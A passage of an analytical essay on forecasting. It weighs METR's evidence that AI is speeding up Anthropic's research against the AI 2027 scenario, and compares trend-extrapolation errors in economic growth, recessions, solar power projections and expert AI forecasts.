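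Showing that AI caused the acceleration is harder. METR is confident that the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute, was not the cause. Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Readers cannot see much of the supporting evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers. Much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations. METR kept and used the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material, so readers know what they are taking on trust.

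Employees report far larger effects on their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. Reports like these are weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. They were using much weaker tools, but the trial shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

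The employees could also be right without contradicting METR's estimate. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55 percent instantly, the whole would go only 2.2 times as fast as it did originally. Any further speedup would have to come from the remaining 45 percent, so it matters which parts of research AI can't yet do. METR found that most of the help still came from assisting people, with some signs that AI systems would soon contribute more on their own.

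The amount of code is another indirect indication. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, assuming the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

METR saw no clear sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop further progress within 12 months, but its researchers had changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times and were not confident in this assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of the findings but thought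 it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

### Whether the scenario is on schedule

METR's estimate allows a second check on *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 50 percent faster by early 2026, twice as fast by the end of that year, and three times as fast in January 2027. thezvi argues that a doubling by October 2026 puts reality several months ahead of the scenario.

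METR estimated the speed of overall progress, which also depends on computing power, so its figures must be converted before they can be compared with the scenario's. Suppose half of the earlier progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that the contribution from computing power continued at its old pace. In METR's central estimate, overall progress is twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the gain. AI alone has then raised the overall speed to 1.8 times the old one, which requires algorithmic progress to be 2.6 times as fast. This is a few months ahead of the scenario and supports thezvi. At the lower end of METR's range, where overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, the same calculation gives about 1.5 times for algorithmic progress. The scenario had reached that speed by early 2026, so reality would be more than half a year behind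 it.

The mechanism has nevertheless passed a test it could have failed. thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026. *AI 2027* described a much larger effect a year and a half in advance. This supports its view of the cause more than its curve, since a constant 10 percent reduction is only one of many forms the acceleration could take.

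It also leaves a large part of the scenario untested. METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. Cunningham and colleagues show that the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms can accelerate without the broad ones that matter to the economy. In the scenario, AI goes on from research to transform the whole economy, and that step needs separate evidence.

### Theories that agree about the past

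A good fit to past data may not show which cause is right. titotal fitted two curves to METR's time horizons, each with three adjustable numbers. One was the superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. The other also grew faster than exponentially but never reached infinity. Both fitted the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second gives a horizon of a few months.

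Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two influential writers on AI risk, had the same difficulty when they debated the speed of AI progress in 2021. They found it surprisingly hard to identify events in the next few years on which their predictions differed. Neither was defending the present trend in economic growth. Christiano had predicted in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be an enormous acceleration. Yudkowsky thought AI might go from modest economic effects to overwhelming power with few stages in between.

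Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one event on which their forecasts differed. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard. Yudkowsky had given the event about twice the probability, so someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should have shifted to about two to one in his favour. Even this shift assumes that the Olympiad was a fair test of their wider disagreement, and early progress in mathematics is weak evidence about whether the last steps to superintelligence will be sudden.

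Like Sempere's critic, Christiano expects smooth progress in measures that attract heavy investment, because researchers will already have found the easy improvements. Before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at research, someone will probably have built one that is useful, and others will have invested in making it better. On this view, jumps are more likely in areas that few people have been trying to improve.

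Yudkowsky objects that a smooth measure can hide an abrupt change in what matters. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, but only humans built cities and rockets. His objection is weak against forecasts of benchmark scores, which companies work hard to raise and which have mostly risen without large jumps. It is stronger against forecasts of consequences, because nobody knows at what score an AI could work without human colleagues. METR found a partial speedup before full automation, which Christiano's account would lead us to expect but Yudkowsky's doesn't rule out. A scenario's author who relies on either theory should therefore look for a point before the main event where their predictions differ.

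### The same test for a slowdown

People who expect AI progress to slow down also need to explain what has sustained the trend and what will change. One proposed cause is calls for restraint. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. Other leading companies supported him, though The Indian Express reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR, which was studying Anthropic at the time, found that the company was improving its models at about twice the old pace. The companies that agreed with Amodei could still act, but a forecaster would need to know which projects they would delay and for how long.

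Limits on computing power are a more convincing cause of a break. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and they note that shortages of electricity or capital may slow this growth. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker have modelled how such a slowdown would affect METR's time horizons. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on computing power, because researchers need it for experiments. Since computing power and time horizons have both grown at steady rates, their model implies that the two growth rates are proportional. If growth in computing power slowed from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, time horizons that had doubled every four months would double every eight.

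This case includes a mechanism and a size for the break, and the early signs are easy to see because companies order chips and arrange power supplies years in advance. The date is less certain because it depends on how much investors will spend. The model also leaves out the feedback from AI speeding up AI research. METR found that progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is some evidence that progress is not strictly proportional to compute, although compute for experiments may have grown faster. If the feedback is as strong as METR thinks, a chip shortage would slow progress less than the model implies, unless experiments are the bottleneck.

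*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's update of January 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of companies' computing budgets. A small budget item can grow much faster than the whole budget, but only for a while. If reinforcement learning started at 1 percent of the total and grew tenfold a year while the total grew 3.3-fold, it would take up the entire budget in just over four years. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total.

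The starting share of 1 percent is invented, and the companies keep the true figures private, so outsiders can't tell how near the limit is. But they can check whether the horizons show the predicted slowdown. METR's chart of November 2026 has a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year, which is still much closer to tenfold than to threefold. This is mild evidence against a slowdown in 2026, but the prediction runs to the end of 2027.

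## Allowing for forecasters' habit of extending recent trends

The prediction that AI time horizons will soon grow more slowly comes from a single post. More often, critics of a scenario point out that banks, agencies and experts publish similar forecasts for 2030 or 2040, and that the scenario falls far outside them. How much this should count against the scenario depends on how such forecasts have gone wrong before. In some fields forecasters have extended recent trends too far, so their figures understate the chance of a break. In others they have expected trends to end too soon, which makes a scenario of continued growth look more extreme than it should.

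### National growth and recessions

*Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) measures how well a country's growth in one decade predicts its growth in the next. It uses data on income per head for 66 countries in the 1950s and 1960s and for up to 142 in later decades. Growth in one decade explained only 6 to 13 percent of the differences in growth between countries in the next. Growth in the 1970s explained practically none of the differences in the 2000s.

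A country that grew one percentage point faster than average in one decade grew only about 0.3 points faster in the next. Statisticians call this pull towards the average *regression to the mean*. As a forecasting rule it is

forecast = m + b × (g − m)

where m is the average growth rate of all countries, g is the country's own recent rate, and b is the share of the difference that persists. Extending the trend means setting b to 1, and ignoring the country's record means setting it to 0. If the average is 2 percent and b is 0.3, a country that has been growing at 9 percent gets a forecast of 4.1 percent.

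China's income per head grew by 9.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2010. At that rate its economy would have grown from 8.9 trillion dollars in 2013 to 60 trillion in 2033. One of the regressions, which also allows for the tendency of poorer countries to catch up, gives growth of 3.9 percent a year and an economy of about 20 trillion in 2033. Pritchett and Summers conclude that forecasters misplace the burden of proof, and that anyone who expects very fast growth to continue should have to explain why, because rapid growth usually slows even when nobody can say what will slow it.

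Forecasters allowed for this tendency, but not enough. In the International Monetary Fund's 2013 forecasts for 185 countries, b was 0.48, while over comparable earlier periods it had been 0.26. For China itself, the IMF was nearly right. It forecast that income per head would grow 6.5 percent a year in 2014–2018, and China's official figures show about that. Over the whole decade to 2023 they show between 5 and 6 percent, a little above the 5 percent that another of the regressions predicted. Fast growth may also last longer than the average b implies. For countries growing faster than average, Pritchett and Summers found a b of 0.44, compared with 0.07 for those growing more slowly.

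Extending the trend works well for countries that already grow at about the average rate, because predicting average growth would give about the same answer. Pritchett and Summers extend Denmark's pre-First World War growth of 1.9 percent a year for 94 years and come within about 1 percent of its actual income in 2010. (They count the years from 1916 but date the starting income to 1910. Counting from 1910 would make the forecast about 11 percent too high.) The United States, with its steady 2 percent growth, is a similar case, so its long record is little evidence of how long 9 percent growth can last.

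Recessions are a much shorter-term test of whether forecasters will predict a departure from normal growth. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) compared forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases. In April of the year before, the average private forecast was for falling output in only five of the 153. By October of the recession year, it was still for growth in 35 of them.

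This record doesn't prove that the forecasters reasoned badly. If a recession has a 12 percent chance and nothing points to one, the best single forecast for next year's growth is positive. Forecasters who predict this way will miss nearly every recession and still be right most of the time. The forecasters in this record falsely predicted a recession only eight times in 1,153 chances. But they revised their forecasts too slowly, and were just as slow after good news as after bad. Even in December of boom years, their forecasts of that year's growth were about 1.5 percentage points too low.

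The same counts show that a forecast of growth is very weak evidence against a recession. Recessions occurred in 11.7 percent of all years in the sample, and in 11.4 percent of the years for which forecasters had predicted growth the previous April. A critic who dismissed a recession scenario because no forecaster expected it would have been relying on almost no evidence. Forecasters rarely predicted a recession that early, but those predictions were far more informative, since a recession followed in five of the 13 cases.

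### Solar power and birth rates

The best-known projections of solar power erred in the other direction. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes an annual Outlook. Its *World Energy Outlook 2012* (2012) reports that solar output grew by 42 percent a year between 2000 and 2010. In the report's central scenario, output rises from 32 TWh in 2010 to 332 TWh in 2020 and 846 TWh in 2035, so growth slows to 26 percent a year in the first decade and 6 percent a year after that.

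If growth had stayed at 42 percent, output would have reached about 1,070 TWh in 2020, but it reached between 800 and 900 TWh. Growth did slow, as the scenario assumed, but so little that the world reached the scenario's 2035 figure roughly fourteen years early. The gap between forecast and outcome is even wider for capacity. pv magazine's *IEA renewables to rival coal by 2035* reports that the scenario projected a total world solar capacity of just over 600 gigawatts (GW) in 2035. The world installed 593 GW in 2024 alone, according to a later column in pv magazine.

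Earlier editions had made the same error as the 2012 edition. Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by the campaign group Greenpeace, compares the Outlooks of 2002 to 2010 with what happened in 2015. They projected that the world would add 1 to 5 GW of solar capacity that year, but it added 50 GW. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey explains that the error recurred because each new edition started from the latest, higher level of annual installations and then held that level roughly constant.

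The IEA rejects the charge of bad forecasting, saying its projections were not forecasts. In a set of answers about its *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), it explains that its Stated Policies Scenario is meant to "hold up a mirror to current plans", and that governments will inevitably change those plans. It says past projections were too low because countries later adopted stronger policies, as China did after 2007. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) repeats that none of its scenarios is a forecast.

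That is a fair defence of the modellers, since a calculation of what present policies would achieve isn't wrong merely because the policies change. But it doesn't justify using such a scenario to show that faster growth is implausible. If governments have repeatedly strengthened their support for solar power, a scenario that holds policy fixed leaves out one of the main causes of the trend. The IEA now warns that its more cautious Current Policies Scenario tends to show new technologies spreading more slowly than they recently have.

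The defence also doesn't cover the agency's market reports, which do contain forecasts. *'Exceptional new normal'* (Evans, 2021) reports that in May 2021 the IEA raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25 percent from its figure six months earlier. Commercial forecasters made similar errors. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, the research firm BloombergNEF expected in 2019 that the world would install between 124 and 157 GW of solar in 2021. Two years later it had raised the range to 160–209 GW. Another firm, Wood Mackenzie, had expected annual installations to peak at 120–125 GW through 2024, and the industry soon passed that.

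The United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which Astral Codex Ten cites, erred in the same way by having the declines level off too soon. This error grows quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women in a country have 1.6 children on average and the figure is falling by 0.05 a year. If the decline continues for ten years, to 1.1, a projection that held the figure at 1.6 will be too high by almost half. Much the same assumption, that a rate will settle near a normal level, improves forecasts of national growth, but it made the birth rate projections worse because the decline had further to go.

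### Forecasting with a damped trend

A forecaster can assume that a trend will weaken without picking a date on which it stops. In a *damped trend*, the projected growth shrinks by a fixed factor each period. The forecast for h periods ahead is

L + b × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

Here L is the present level, b is now the latest growth per period, and φ is a number between 0 and 1. When φ is 1, the formula extends the trend unchanged. When φ is 0, it predicts no further change, as Armstrong and Collopy did for trends that run against the forces acting on them.

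Suppose the tenant's rent is 1,000 euros, last year's increase was 30 euros, and φ is 0.8. The next five increases are 24, 19.20, 15.36, 12.29 and 9.83 euros, so the rent after five years is about 1,081 euros. Adding 30 euros every year would take it to 1,150. The damped forecast never exceeds 1,120 euros, because the increases add up to at most b × φ/(1 − φ), or 120 euros.

Damping has a good record in the M-Competition and its successors. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) summarizes the evidence. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie tested a forecasting method on the first contest's 1,001 series, once with a straight trend and once with a damped trend, and the damped version was more accurate at longer horizons. A similar comparison on the 3,003 series of the third contest (M3) gave the same result. Gardner and McKenzie also concluded that forecasters should damp more heavily when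 a series is noisy or its trend erratic, since part of the apparent trend is then probably chance.

These results are averages over thousands of series, most of them from business and economics, and the forecasts extended no more than six years ahead. They support some damping as a default when a forecaster knows nothing special about a series. They don't show how much damping suits a particular trend, and a small difference in the annual factor φ can greatly change a ten-year forecast. Applied to the logarithm of solar output, with growth of 42 percent as the starting trend, the formula reproduces the IEA's projection of 332 TWh for 2020 if φ is about 0.92. The actual outcome was about two and a half times as large, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.99.

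The formula also differs from regression to the mean in its long-run growth rate. A damped trend moves towards zero growth, while Pritchett and Summers' forecast for a fast-growing country moves towards the 2 percent that countries achieve on average. The choice hardly matters for a forecast two or three years ahead, but over thirty years it determines whether the economy stops growing or nearly doubles.

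### How people extend a series

Experiments suggest why the same habit can produce both kinds of error. Harvey and Reimers showed people graphs of 50 past values, such as a company's sales, and asked them to mark the next eight. After exclusions, the first experiment had 662 participants, who each worked through 20 graphs. Their forecasts fell below the true path when a series was rising steeply (damping) and tended to lie above it when a series was flattening out (anti-damping). Both errors were larger when the points were more scattered.

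One older explanation is that people start from the last value and adjust too little for the trend. That can't account for anti-damping, which is too large an adjustment. Another is that people's forecasts drift towards the average of the graphs they have just seen. In the first two experiments, people did forecast lower values for a series when the other graphs were shallow than when they were steep. But in a third experiment each person saw only one graph, and the 965 people whose answers counted still damped steep trends and, to a lesser extent, anti-damped a flattening one.

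Harvey and Reimers conclude that people already have an idea of how fast things normally grow and shift their forecasts towards it. This fits an earlier study they cite, in which the psychologist Gideon Keren asked people in Canada and Israel to forecast food prices that were rising exponentially. Both groups guessed too low, but the Israelis, who had lived with much higher inflation, underestimated by less.

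In these experiments the computer continued each series along its original curve, so any damping counted as a mistake. Outside the laboratory many trends weaken, and damping often makes forecasts more accurate. The participants were also volunteers making quick guesses with a mouse, while the IMF and the IEA use models and staff. Still, professional forecasters similarly expected growth to slow in both China and solar power. Differences in national growth persisted only about half as much as the IMF assumed, while solar power's growth hardly slowed. Whether forecasters extend trends too far therefore depends as much on how the trends in a field behave as on the forecasters.

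People also extend trends in the forecasts themselves. Hohle and Teigen (2015), in *Forecasting forecasts*, told 62 students in Oslo about a fictional climate scientist who had predicted in 2013 that the sea would rise by 40 cm this century. Half of the students read that her earlier prediction had been 20 cm, and half that it had been 60 cm. All the students then guessed what she would predict ten years later. The average guess was 50 cm among those told her earlier prediction was 20 cm, and 37 cm among those told it was 60 cm.

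A second study, with 243 Americans, used forecasts of the probability of a given rise in temperature. Whether the forecaster was a scientist or a computer program, most participants expected the probability to change further in the same direction, and only about 10 percent kept to the latest figure. Keeping to it would usually be better, because revisions to a good forecast aren't predictable. A forecaster who already expects to raise her estimate next year should raise it now.

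Forecasters don't always meet that standard. An and colleagues found that economists change their growth forecasts in small steps, and that one cut tends to follow another. The IEA also raised its solar power projections repeatedly. Someone who knows of such a record can reasonably expect another revision in the same direction, but two forecasts alone don't establish one. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates for advanced AI later, and in April 2026 it moved them earlier again, so anyone who had expected the dates to keep getting later would have been wrong within four months.

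### Expert forecasts of AI

Some forecasters have overestimated AI progress and others have underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with unusually good forecasting records, compared expert forecasts with recent benchmark results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026). It concluded that the results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad, to which Christiano had given only an 8 percent chance, also suggests that forecasters have underestimated progress.

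*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress for 2025 than its forecasters later measured. An analyst who raises every AI forecast because experts have been too cautious would make that scenario's error worse. The correction has to be specific to the forecasters and the quantity they are forecasting, as well as to the subject. Experts who underestimate test scores may overestimate how soon firms will use the systems, and an analyst can't learn that from a record of benchmark forecasts.

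### What agreement among forecasters adds

Ten forecasts that agree look like strong evidence against a scenario that contradicts them all. If they extend the same recent data by similar methods, they will also share most of their errors. Suppose each of n forecasts has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average's error is then

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

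With ten independent forecasts, ρ is zero and the variance falls to a tenth of s². If ρ is 0.8, a made-up but not extreme figure, the variance falls only to 0.82 s². The ten forecasts are then worth about 1.2 independent ones, and adding a thousand more would barely reduce the variance.

In April of the year before each recession, private forecasters missed 148 of the 153 recessions and the IMF missed 147. An and colleagues describe the two sets of forecasts as virtually identical, so anyone who treated the IMF as a second opinion was in effect counting the same forecast twice. A critic who cites a consensus should therefore look for forecasts that could have differed, such as one based on firms' orders and another that extends past output. Agreement between those is a stronger objection to the scenario.

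Defenders make the opposite mistake when they cite solar power as proof that experts underestimate change. Such a bias can be narrow, as one agency's Outlooks show. In their pv magazine column, Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland describe checking every edition from 1993 to 2022. They found that the projections had largely underestimated the growth of solar power but had mostly been accurate for total energy demand. They advocate an energy system run entirely on renewables, so they had no obvious reason to overstate the agency's accuracy on demand. If the bias didn't extend to another quantity in the same publication, there is little reason to assume it applies to forecasts of AI, or even of nuclear power.

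Even for solar power, the old correction may no longer fit. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that the IEA expected the world to add almost 600 GW in 2025, somewhat over 500 in 2026, and about 540 a year by 2035. Lopez and his colleagues expect additions to pass 1,000 GW a year by 2030 and think they may reach 3,000 in the following decade. The IEA's flat forecast is open to doubt because it resembles earlier ones that were wrong. But the IEA made those errors when solar power was a tiny industry growing by around 40 percent a year. At that rate, annual additions would rise from 600 GW in 2025 to more than 17,000 GW in 2035, which is more than the 15,500 GW of total solar capacity that the most ambitious scenario in the 2022 Outlook has for the world in 2050.
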